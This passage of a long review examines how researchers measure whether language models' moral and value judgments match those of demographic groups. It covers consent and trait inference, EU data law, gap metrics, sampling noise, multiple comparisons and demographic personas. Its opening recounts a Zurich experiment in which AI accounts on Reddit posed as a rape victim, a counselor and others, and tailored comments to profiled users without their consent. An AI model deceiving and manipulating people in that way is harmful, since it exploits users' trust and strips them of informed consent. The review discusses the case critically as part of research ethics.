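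The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it was over. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, replied that deceiving people without their consent was not low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University lab, thought the forum had suffered because members could no longer trust that they were debating people. The moderators also objected to the profiling. 9to5Mac quotes their complaint that the AI had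 targeted posters "in personal ways that they did not sign up for".

A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers did not follow this advice, which was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, arguing that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. The researchers later apologized and decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left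 before the experiment began, so the researchers alone were responsible.

Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands". Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling was a concern, but had not yet opened a formal investigation because it was unclear whether the university or individuals had run the study.

Most alignment studies of forums only analyze what people have already written. The moderators were happy to help researchers who asked first, and objected to this team because it had manipulated members rather than just observing them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI comments, lists four objections from the community: lack of consent, undisclosed automation, impersonation and personalization without permission. A study that only analyzes existing comments avoids automation and impersonation, but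 researchers who infer traits from those comments still do so without consent.

Observing people can also distress them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a paper after complaints and apologized to the online community they had studied.

### Objections to inference

Many studies publish only group results, and Russo and colleagues say they conducted all their analyses at the aggregate level. But a researcher who groups commenters by an inferred trait must first guess that trait for each person. Aggregate reporting therefore addresses some objections to inference better than others.

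Someone who publishes a comment agrees to let strangers read it, but not to let them infer the writer's religion. Zaman and Garimella avoided this problem by telling people the study's aims and paying them to donate their chats. Even with consent, they chose not to infer caste because doing so might legitimize automated caste profiling. Reporting results in aggregate lowers the risk to people who have not consented. An ethics committee may waive consent if the risk is low and asking is impractical, but expecting people to refuse is not a good reason to avoid asking them.

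Inference can also take information out of the setting where people shared it. Someone might discuss religious doubts in one forum and judge family quarrels in another, without expecting anyone to connect the two. Both sets of comments are public, but together they reveal something the person told neither audience. Researchers who publish only averages have still connected the comments. They could avoid this by using comments from a single forum, but would then have less evidence for the inference.

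A correct guess exposes the person by creating a new record, such as a list of accounts and their owners' probable religions. The list could leak, or a court could demand it. Aggregate reporting helps most with this objection, provided the researcher deletes the individual labels and does not report on very small groups. If a paper reported that the only three commenters who faulted the writer in a certain thread were Muslim, any reader could find the three accounts, because their verdicts are public.

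Wrong guesses cause a different kind of harm. In Zaman and Garimella's test, the model misclassified about a quarter of Nigerian users and half of Pakistani users as being from other countries, often the United States or Britain. An aggregate study with such errors counts people's judgments toward a group they don't belong to and omits them from their own group's results, though nobody loses a job or a loan because of it. Averages make these errors harder to notice, so the remedy is to check the labels against self-reports.

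Some people would object even to a classifier that made no mistakes. Inferring gender or religion from behavior can suggest that there is a normal way for women or Muslims to behave, and that anyone who behaves differently is an exception. A researcher can fairly reply that a statistical association doesn't define a group if the paper describes "users of feminine-associated forums", but not if it calls them "women". Publishing only averages could make this problem worse, because it turns guesses about individuals into claims about everyone in the group.

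### The case for measuring

Against these objections, Andrus and colleagues make the case for demographic data in the title of their 2021 paper, *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. EU lawmakers similarly describe detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, because it protects people from discrimination. One of their examples is a tool that assesses applications for public permits or licenses. If the tool rejects members of a religious minority more often but nobody records religion, the minority will struggle to prove it and the developer won't know to fix it.

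The same argument applies to moral advice. A model's moral judgments can match a country's overall judgments while differing greatly from those of its religious or secular citizens. A study that reports only group-level results can reveal this difference without publishing anyone's label.

Researchers can measure personal traits without inferring them, by asking people. Nearly all the participants in the PRISM dataset stated their religion when asked. Inference meant to reveal differences between groups can also hide them, because labeling errors can shrink a real difference almost to zero. The case for inference is strongest when nobody can ask the people concerned, the possible harm is serious, and a validation sample shows that the labels are accurate. A study of everyday dilemmas rarely meets the first condition, because its researchers can recruit a panel and ask its members.

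### What EU law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about people who can be identified, including by an online identifier, so using pseudonymous usernames doesn't automatically exempt a study. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not special categories, but researchers still need a legal basis under Article 6 to process them, as they do for any personal data.

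The EU AI Act adds a narrower ban. Article 5 prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by certain sensitive traits.

| Trait | Special category under the GDPR | AI Act bans inferring it from biometric data |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No | No |
| Gender | No | No |
| Political opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Religious beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Race only |

Biometric data come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as facial images. The ban could therefore cover a tool that infers religion from profile photos, but would not normally cover one that uses comment text or a list of forums.

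The GDPR's special categories can include traits that a person never stated. In Case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some people in the public sector to publish declarations of their private interests online, including their partner's name, which could reveal their sexual orientation. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the Court held that data which may indirectly reveal sensitive information also count as special category data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, C-252/21, the Court added that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

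A list of the forums where someone has commented may become special category data when a researcher uses it to estimate that person's politics. The rules for such data apply even if the method is inaccurate. They also apply if the researcher publishes only averages, because scoring each account already counts as processing.

Researchers can rely on several exceptions in Article 9, including explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. It might apply to a commenter who writes "I'm a Catholic", but is harder to apply to one whose religion can only be guessed from their choice of forums. The research exemption, Article 9(2)(j), permits processing that is necessary for scientific research or statistics. It requires a basis in EU or national law, proportionate use of the data and specific safeguards. Article 89 adds that researchers should use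 no more personal data than they need, and should use data that don't identify anyone when that is enough. Because the exemption depends partly on national law, researchers in different EU countries may face different requirements.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but that data protection law still applies. A researcher who builds a tool just to infer commenters' religion may therefore be exempt from the AI Act but must still comply with the GDPR.

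### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. As of December 2026, its amendments on AI have become law, but its proposed amendments to the GDPR have not.

The AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It added Article 4a to the EU AI Act. Previously, only providers of high-risk AI systems were permitted to use special category data to detect and correct bias. The article extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers (those who use AI systems in their work).

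The permission is still an exception with strict conditions. For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The user of the data must also:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough
- protect the data with measures such as pseudonymization and strict access controls
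- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why using the data was strictly necessary.

Article 4a would probably not cover a study of the tuition dilemma, since a difference between a model's answers and religious people's answers is unlikely to cause illegal discrimination. It might cover a test of a model that advises officials on benefit claims. Even then, its condition on sharing data with other parties appears to prohibit researchers from sending people's posts to an outside company's model for labeling, or sharing the labeled data with other researchers.

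The proposed changes to the GDPR could matter more for alignment studies. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) that the Council's version would introduce a common definition of scientific research, with limited exemptions from some GDPR duties. It would also allow some uses of sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems. As of 24 November, negotiations could not begin because the European Parliament had not adopted its own position.

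Accounts of the Council's text differ on how it would treat pseudonyms. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the text keeps the current definition of personal data and clarifies when a person is identifiable (*EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The Paypers, drawing on the privacy group noyb, reports that pseudonyms such as user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR (*EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). If so, some studies of Reddit accounts might face far fewer restrictions. Until the law changes, researchers should follow the existing rules.

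### A contrast with the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The US Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, applies when researchers interact with participants or use identifiable private information. Public forum posts generally don't count as private, so researchers can often study them without consent, whatever traits they infer. An experiment like the one on r/changemyview would fall under the rule because the researchers interact with forum users.

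US state laws can also differ from the GDPR in what they treat as sensitive. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to businesses rather than universities, includes religious beliefs but not political opinions, while the GDPR includes both.

### Can researchers infer partisanship but not religion?

Russo and colleagues estimated commenters' partisanship but declined to infer their religion, reasoning that users may volunteer the first while the second is inaccessible.

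This reason is weak. Some commenters state their party, but that does not give a researcher permission to guess everyone else's. People also volunteer their religion, and in the audit of ChatGPT messages they did so more often than they mentioned politics. Someone who posts every day in a forum for Muslims leaves as public a trace as someone who posts in a forum for conservatives. The GDPR lists both religious beliefs and political opinions as special categories of data.

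There are better reasons for treating partisanship and religion differently. Waller and Anderson had tested their partisan scores against other data, at least for whole forums, but did not provide a similar scale for religion. Religion would also be harder to score because it has many categories, some with few members. These are good reasons to avoid an untested method, but they would no longer apply if someone developed a reliable one.

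The consequences of exposure may differ too. Being identified as a Democrat in the United States is usually less dangerous than being identified as a former Muslim in a country that punishes people for leaving Islam. But political dissent can be just as dangerous under an authoritarian government, so the risk depends on where people live as well as on the trait.

Russo and colleagues limited the risk by removing usernames and releasing rewritten dilemmas instead of the original posts, and the research exemption may cover their work. But these protections would work equally well for inferring religion. Researchers who consider it unethical to infer religion without consent should therefore apply the same standard to partisanship, unless they can point to a difference in accuracy or risk. Inferring age and gender is easier to justify legally, but researchers can still get them wrong.

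### A decision procedure

Researchers can work through four options in order, separately for each trait, and stop at the first that fits.

1. **Ask.** If the researchers can contact the people or recruit a panel, they should explain why they want the information, obtain explicit consent for sensitive traits and let people skip any question. Most studies of everyday dilemmas can stop here.

2. **Use aggregates.** Some comparisons don't require a label for any individual. For example, researchers can apply the reasoning behind BIRDiE to regions instead of surnames, and estimate the gap between religious and secular people from regions with different shares of each. This assumes that religious people judge alike in every region, and that secular people do too. If that is doubtful, the researchers should report only the difference between regions. For a forum, they should also consult the moderators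 before starting.

3. **Infer with consent and validation.** People who can give consent can usually answer a question as well, so this option mainly suits donated data when only some donors can be reached again. A random sample of donors should report the trait themselves. Before seeing the verdicts, the researchers should decide how much error they will accept for each group, and drop the trait if the labels are worse than that. They should process the text on their own computers where possible and delete the individual labels afterward. If an ethics committee waives consent for a low-risk trait, the study still needs validation.

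4. **Leave the trait out and say so.** The statement should appear beside the main result: "We did not record religion. The model may agree with some religious groups much less than the pooled figure suggests." Calling the result a conservative lower bound would require evidence that the missing information could only improve the measured agreement.

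## Scoring a model's agreement with each group

Researchers who have recorded people's traits can compare a model with everyone together (the pooled gap) or with each group separately (group gaps). A good pooled score does not guarantee good group scores, so the "conservative lower bound" that Russo and colleagues describe can't be a general rule. Both scores also contain sampling noise, which makes a model look less aligned with small groups than with large ones.

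### Distance on a rating scale

When a question has two possible verdicts, the gap between a model and a group is the difference between two percentages. Many surveys offer four, five or eleven answers, and researchers can then measure the gap in several ways.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but a measure that ignores order gives both models the same score. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of the people choose 1 and half choose 2 on a four-point scale, while the model always chooses 3. Half of the answers must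 move two steps and half must move one, so the distance is 1.5. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance, gives 0.5. With only two options, the result is the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers choosing either option.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the total variation distance for questions whose answers have no natural order, such as a list of reasons. This distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

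Other studies score a single answer from the model. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, measured how far a model's rating was from a group's average rating. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 5, a model that answers 3 has no error on this measure, although nobody in the group agrees with it. Wightman and colleagues took the model's most common answer and compared it with each person's:

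score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

They then averaged over questions and people. This produces a score for every individual, which researchers can relate to many traits at once, but it measures something different from distributional alignment. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale:

| Model's answers | Average distance from a person | Person-by-person score | Score from Wasserstein distance |
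|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Spread evenly from 1 to 5 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Always 1 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A model that perfectly reproduces the spread of human answers gets a lower person-by-person score than one that always picks the middle answer. A study of distributional alignment should therefore compare the distributions of human and model answers. (The second row averages over all the model's answers because no single answer is the most common.)

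### Testing the lower-bound claim

Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size accept an act, and a model accepts it half the time. The gap between the model and the pooled groups is 0, because 50% of all the people accept the act, but the model's acceptance rate differs from each group's by 40 percentage points.

The opposite can't happen. Let w be each group's share of the people, p its acceptance rate and m the model's acceptance rate, and let Σ mean a sum over the groups. The overall human rate is the weighted average of the group rates, so:

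pooled gap = |Σ wp − m| = |Σ w(p − m)| ≤ Σ w|p − m| = average group gap

The inequality in the middle is the triangle inequality. It holds because positive and negative differences can cancel if we add them before taking the absolute value. The two sides are equal only if the model is at least as lenient as every group or at least as harsh as every group. In the earlier example, younger judges accepted the refusal to pay tuition 80% of the time, older judges 40% and the model 95%. The group gaps of 15 and 55 points average 35, which is also the pooled gap.

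The same reasoning applies when researchers divide the groups further. For a fixed set of model answers, splitting younger and older judges by religion can raise the average group gap or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Leaving out a trait can therefore overstate the model's average agreement with the groups but can't understate it. This makes the pooled gap a lower bound on average disagreement and the agreement it implies an upper bound, the reverse of what Russo and colleagues say. Some groups, such as the younger judges, can still be closer to the model than the pooled gap suggests.

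Russo and colleagues may have meant that a model would match people better if it knew their culture and religion. On that reading, their score is a lower bound only if supplying the missing traits always improves agreement. Their results give little reason to expect this, since prompts with stated or inferred traits left average gaps of 29 and 27 points, compared with 25 for GPT-4o mini without any. Sun and colleagues found that naming a group in the prompt reduced some models' errors and increased others', while in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* it improved the match for every group except liberals.

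Disagreement between groups can produce a large average gap even when the model isn't at fault. When one group accepts an act at a rate of 90% and another at 10%, the lowest possible average gap is 40 points, which any acceptance rate between those figures gives. In the tuition example, the lowest possible average is 20 points, so 15 of the model's 35 points were avoidable. Santurkar and colleagues similarly note of their own scores that no model can match every group perfectly when the groups disagree. If every person counted as a separate group and people were evenly divided, the average gap would be 50 points for any model. Researchers should therefore report both the measured average gap and the lowest one that a single acceptance rate could achieve.

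Differences can also cancel between dilemmas. If a model's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points above a group's on one dilemma and 20 points below it on another, their average rates across the two are the same. To prevent this, researchers should calculate the absolute gap for each dilemma before averaging.

### The sampling floor

Even a model that matched people perfectly would rarely get a gap of zero, because each side's answers are only a sample. The average gap that chance alone would produce is the sampling floor. If people and model both accept an act at a rate p, and a study has n human verdicts and k model answers, then approximately:

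sampling floor = 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/k)

The factor of 0.8 converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference. Russo and colleagues had 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 dilemmas, or 32 per dilemma, and collected as many model answers. With an even split, the floor is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With 95% acceptance, it is about 4 points. Noise accounts for only a small part of the apparent decline in alignment on divisive dilemmas, because the gap for GPT models rose to about 34 points.

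The floor also depends on the size of the group. The table assumes an even split:

| Human verdicts per dilemma | 32 model answers | 100 model answers | 1,000 model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 points | 15 points | 14 points |
| 32 | 10 points | 8 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 4 points | 2 points |

Suppose 24 of 32 commenters belong to a majority and eight to a minority, and both groups accept an act at exactly the model's rate. With 32 model answers, chance produces an average gap of about 11 points for the majority and 16 for the minority. The model would wrongly appear to favor the majority. Adding dilemmas doesn't remove these gaps, because they are never negative and so can't average out to zero. Generating more model answers helps only a little when few people have judged each dilemma.

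One remedy is to compare groups using equally large random samples from each. Another is to square the gaps and subtract the part due to chance:

corrected squared gap = (h − m)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1) − m(1 − m)/(k − 1)

Here h and m are the observed human and model rates. A researcher should average the corrected figures over all the dilemmas before taking the square root, since individual figures can be negative. Suppose the squared gaps average 0.040, a typical gap of 20 points. With 32 answers on each side and nearly even splits, the correction is about 0.016. Subtracting it leaves 0.024, a typical gap of about 15 points.

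A coin toss is another comparison. Russo and colleagues grouped dilemmas by how evenly commenters had split, so the human acceptance rate in the most divisive group should lie between 40% and 60%. If a fair coin were tossed 32 times for each of these dilemmas, its share of heads would differ from the human acceptance rate by about 8 points on average, a much smaller gap than that of any model they tested without steering. A small gap on such dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that a model understands why people disagree.

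When Russo and colleagues steered models with descriptions of people's values, the gap on these dilemmas fell to 5 points, below the 8 expected from a coin flip. A model would get about 5 points by accepting each act exactly half the time, but independent samples of 32 would normally vary more than that. The result needs an explanation, such as a larger number of model answers, before anyone treats it as near-perfect agreement.

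### Ten models and 50,116 people

The most detailed evidence on group scores comes from Wightman and colleagues, who used the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the survey's value questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, 20 times each, and used each model's most common answer. They compared people by country and by 15 social traits, including education, occupation, religion and time spent online.

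The table shows four of the differences, averaged over the models. The last column converts them to steps on a five-point scale, using the published formula.

| Trait | Higher agreement | Lower agreement | Difference in score | Steps on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.0095 | 0.05 |
| Household finances | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.0385 | 0.19 |
| Denomination | Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 | 0.26 |
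| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 |

The sample is large enough to detect even the gender difference, which is equivalent to a difference of one step on one question in 20. More surprisingly, people on farms or in the countryside agreed with the models more than city dwellers did, and people who spent the least time online agreed more than moderate users did. The youngest and oldest generations both scored below average, but this result comes from averaging models with different patterns, and few of the models show it individually.

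The country difference is the largest partly because it compares the extremes of 30 countries, while gender has only two categories in the analysis. A fairer comparison is the share of variation in individual scores that country and the other traits each explain. Country alone explained about as much as all 15 traits together, or more. Its share was between 15% and 22% for most models, but 7.3% for Mistral Large and 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Country and traits combined explained from 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

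Reweighting the countries to have a similar mix of traits barely reduced the spread between them. Wightman and colleagues gave more weight to people who were unusual for their country but typical of the whole sample. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5. But reweighting did not fully balance the countries on religious denomination, which had the widest differences in agreement, so the test is weakest for the social trait that most plausibly explains the spread.

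The choice of questions mattered more than the reweighting. On Schwartz's 21 items alone, country became much less important for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. It remained much more informative than the traits only for Claude Opus 4.6. The full set of questions also covers climate change, gender equality and trust in institutions, where national politics and media may have more influence. A study limited to abstract values could give the same score to two people who disagree about adoption by same-sex couples.

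### Answer style and unstable scores

Group scores can also reflect how people use a scale. To see how much this mattered, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Any difference between its group scores had to come from how far each group's answers were from the midpoint. Its scores differed between groups, but not in a way that could explain the main results.

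Answer style is a more serious problem for comparisons between models. Wightman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose middle answers. These models also had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708, while the lowest score was 0.581. Their scores may reflect real agreement, but as the example of the evenly spread answers shows, avoiding both ends of the scale can raise a model's person-by-person score.

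The overall scores were also unstable. Resampling only the people gave DeepSeek V4 a 95% interval about 0.001 wide. Resampling its 20 answers per question as well widened the interval to 0.594–0.650, because its most common answer often changed. The differences between social groups stayed much the same. The study's finding that models agree more with well-off people is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the models by overall score.

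Both forms of resampling kept nearly the same questions, so they show how much the results depend on which people answered and how the model happened to respond, but not whether other questions would give the same pattern. To generalize to new dilemmas, a study should resample the dilemmas too.

### An earlier American study

Santurkar and colleagues had done similar research on the United States, using 1,498 survey questions, 60 demographic groups and nine models that are now long obsolete. They compared each model's answer probabilities with the distribution of answers in each group. On average across topics, most models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differed from each other.

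A score of 1 means that a model's answers match a group's perfectly. OpenAI trained ada only to predict text, and trained text-davinci-003 further with human feedback. The two models' scores by ideology show why a ranking of groups isn't enough.

| Ideology | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
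| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |

The later model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, the kind of result the paper became known for. But it was further than ada from every group, including liberals, so saying that it "shared liberals' opinions" would leave out most of what had changed. Its answers were often concentrated on one option, such as more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, which overstated the views of even the groups it most resembled.

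### Other explanations for group differences

A group can have a low score because of which dilemmas its members judged. Suppose a model matches 90% of individual verdicts on easy dilemmas and 60% on divisive ones, whatever the judge's age. If 80% of younger judges' verdicts concern easy dilemmas, the model matches 84% of their verdicts. If only 40% of older judges' verdicts concern easy dilemmas, it matches 72% of theirs. This 12-point difference comes entirely from the mix of dilemmas, and having everyone judge the same ones removes it.

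In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) examined such problems by comparing three models' ratings with about 220,000 human ratings of offensive language or hate speech from five datasets. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with women's than with men's in four datasets and less strongly in the fifth. Models matched Hispanic raters slightly better than White raters in one dataset and worse in two others. The only difference consistent across all five datasets was that the models matched White raters better than Black raters.

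The researchers then tried to predict whether a model would give exactly the same rating as a particular person. Gender, ethnicity and the dataset predicted very little, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added:

- how much people disagreed about the text
- how offensive the person found it compared with its other raters
- how close the person's rating was to the average for their gender and ethnicity
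- the rating itself, because models tended to rate texts as offensive.

This shows that texts and individuals matter far more than demographic labels for predicting a match, but group differences may still be real. The coefficient for Black raters became more negative after the adjustment, going from −0.071 to −0.118. Since models matched about 60% of all ratings, these coefficients mean that models matched Black raters less often than White raters by roughly 2 percentage points before the adjustment and 3 after it.

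Some of the added variables may also be part of the difference under study. If experience of abuse makes members of a group more sensitive to certain insults, adjusting for sensitivity leaves out one reason a model's judgments differ from theirs. As with political and age differences, researchers should report group gaps both before and after adjustment.

The sampling floor offers another explanation. Sun and colleagues found that nine models' ratings of offensiveness and politeness were closer to White people's average ratings than to Black or Asian people's. But their dataset had far more White raters. Suppose six White people and one Black person rate a text, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. A model that predicted both groups' true averages perfectly would still, on average, miss the observed White average by 0.33 points and the observed Black average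 by 0.80. Noise in the averages could therefore explain some of the reported bias.

Noise in the group averages probably doesn't explain all of the lower agreement with Black raters. Alipour and colleagues used individual ratings to predict exact matches, so their result did not depend on noisy averages in the same way, and they still found a lower match for Black raters. The evidence that this difference exists is good, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The evidence also comes from ratings of offensive language, and may not carry over to dilemmas about family and money.

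### Many comparisons and small groups

A study that tests 60 group differences at the usual 5% level will produce three false positives on average if no groups differ. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95%. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below about 0.0008 to count as significant.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Alipour and colleagues used, gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.200, only one result passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and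 0.05, so three results pass.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) illustrates several of these difficulties. The researchers surveyed 500 people on 25 questions about legal standards, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half said what was reasonable, and the rest said what was ideal. They then asked 26 models, 20 times each, what was reasonable. Across all the questions, the models' answers were more similar to those of men, White people, people aged 45 or over and people with degrees.

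The differences were small, from 0.10 standard deviations for gender to 0.25 for education. They were highly statistically significant, but the tests used simulated sets of answers, which the researchers created by drawing repeatedly from the real ones. Judging from the published figures, they drew about 10,000 sets per group, although only about 250 people had answered the questions about what was reasonable. Drawing more sets would make the results more significant without adding any information about people.

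The human groups differed little. After a Bonferroni correction, only three differences remained significant across 25 questions and four traits. Women and men disagreed about interest rates and the price of a demonstration permit, and people with and without degrees disagreed about lawyers' fees. When human groups give similar answers, a model can't be much closer to one than to another, but it can still be far from all of them. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. Scores for each demographic group would draw attention away from that much larger difference.

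Patel and colleagues combined all non-White respondents because the individual groups were small. Only about 24 Black people answered the questions about what was reasonable. Combining the groups made the comparison more precise but uninformative about Black or Asian people in particular, two groups that may differ from each other as much as from White people.

Groups defined by several traits, such as religious women over 60, are smaller still. Splitting a sample of 1,000 by two genders, four age bands, five religious categories and three party groups gives 120 groups averaging about eight people each. With 100 model answers, the sampling floor for a group of eight is about 15 points. Sun and colleagues left out such combinations for lack of data. Alipour and colleagues combined gender with ethnicity and found even less consistency across datasets than for either trait alone.

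With larger samples, researchers can test whether intersections matter without scoring each one. Wightman and colleagues compared a prediction that added up the effects of all the traits with a flexible one that allowed any combination to have its own effect. The flexible prediction was hardly more accurate for nine of the ten models, so large intersectional effects are unlikely on those questions. Small groups could still be exceptions, since they have little influence on overall accuracy. Wightman and colleagues also displayed scores for each social group within each country, but left blank any combination with fewer than 30 people, which is a sensible minimum for publishing a separate score.

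### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a group score:

1. **The scores themselves.** Give the pooled gap, every planned group gap with its 95% interval, and the average group gap beside the lowest average that a single acceptance rate could achieve. Include the acceptance rates, because a gap alone doesn't show whether the model was more lenient or harsher.
2. **Sample sizes and the sampling floor.** State how many people from each group judged each dilemma, how many answers the model gave, and what gap chance alone would produce.
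3. **Points of comparison.** *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports the distance between people and random answers alongside its models' scores. The gap between two familiar human groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, is also easy to interpret.
4. **The dilemmas.** Report easy and divisive dilemmas separately, and say whether every group judged the same ones.
5. **The groups.** Explain how the study obtained each label, with error rates for any it inferred, since misclassification can hide a gap. List the groups that the researchers combined and whether they decided to do so before seeing the verdicts.
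6. **The number of comparisons.** Include those that found nothing, and name the correction used.
7. **The model's answers.** Give the model version, date, prompt, language and sampling settings, along with the rates of refusals and middle answers.
8. **The missing traits.** Beside the pooled gap, name the traits that the study did not record.

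## Simulating groups with demographic personas and value profiles

A model whose answers differ widely from a group's might still reproduce that group's judgments on request. Researchers test this by giving the model a demographic persona, a prompt to answer as a person with given traits. For the tuition dilemma, the prompt might read: "You are a 70-year-old woman. Is the refusal acceptable or unacceptable?" If personas worked, researchers could estimate the judgments of people they can't survey, and a chatbot could describe how different groups would judge a case.

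### What counts as reproducing a group

The table shows how often judges and model accept the refusal in the earlier tuition example, and adds three invented sets of persona results.

| | Younger | Older | Difference | Average group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real judges | 80% | 40% | 40 points | – |
| Model without a persona | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 35 points |
| Harsher personas | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
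| Exaggerated personas | 95% | 5% | 90 points | 25 points |
| Accurate personas | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 5 points |

All three sets reduce the average group gap, but only the last comes close to reproducing the groups. The harsher personas correct the model's leniency but don't distinguish old from young, and the exaggerated personas more than double the real difference between old and young.

A test should therefore compare the model's answers, with and without the persona, to those of the same real people. It should also compare the differences between personas with the differences between the real groups. On a rating scale, a persona's answers should be as spread out as the group's, since members of a group disagree with each other.

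### Personas in the Moral Machine

Kim and colleagues had three models judge 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment on self-driving cars. They used seven pairs of opposing personas, covering age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture. Each prompt stated the persona's trait, such as "You are a conservative person", and asked for responses that mirrored that persona's knowledge and abilities. The models, now old, were a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a small Llama 2 model from the same year, and GPT-4o from May 2024.

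For each persona, the researchers calculated nine AMCEs, one for each preference, such as saving the young or saving people of high status. They then measured how far apart two opposing personas were:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between their nine AMCEs)

Real participants had differed most by age and gender, and little by politics. GPT-4o was fairly stable across most pairs of personas, but its conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. That distance would amount to a gap of 24 percentage points in how often they made a given choice if they differed on only one preference, or 8 points on each of nine preferences if they differed equally on all of them. Much of the difference came from social status, with the conservative persona favoring high-status characters and the progressive persona favoring low-status ones.

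This resembles the exaggerated personas in the table. GPT-4o turned a trait that hardly mattered to people's choices into the one that mattered most.

Kim and colleagues compared each persona with the real participants who shared its trait. GPT-4o's distance from people was 0.85 without a persona, 0.71 for older personas and 1.16 for progressive ones. These scores don't show whether the personas helped, because there is no score comparing GPT-4o without a persona to only the older or only the progressive participants. The "older" personas were aged 32 to 75, so we can learn little about the elderly from this result.

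### Which groups personas help

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) made the missing comparison by scoring each model with and without a persona against the same group's ratings. They tested 23 models with downloadable weights on judging how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, using 43,402 ratings from 971 people.

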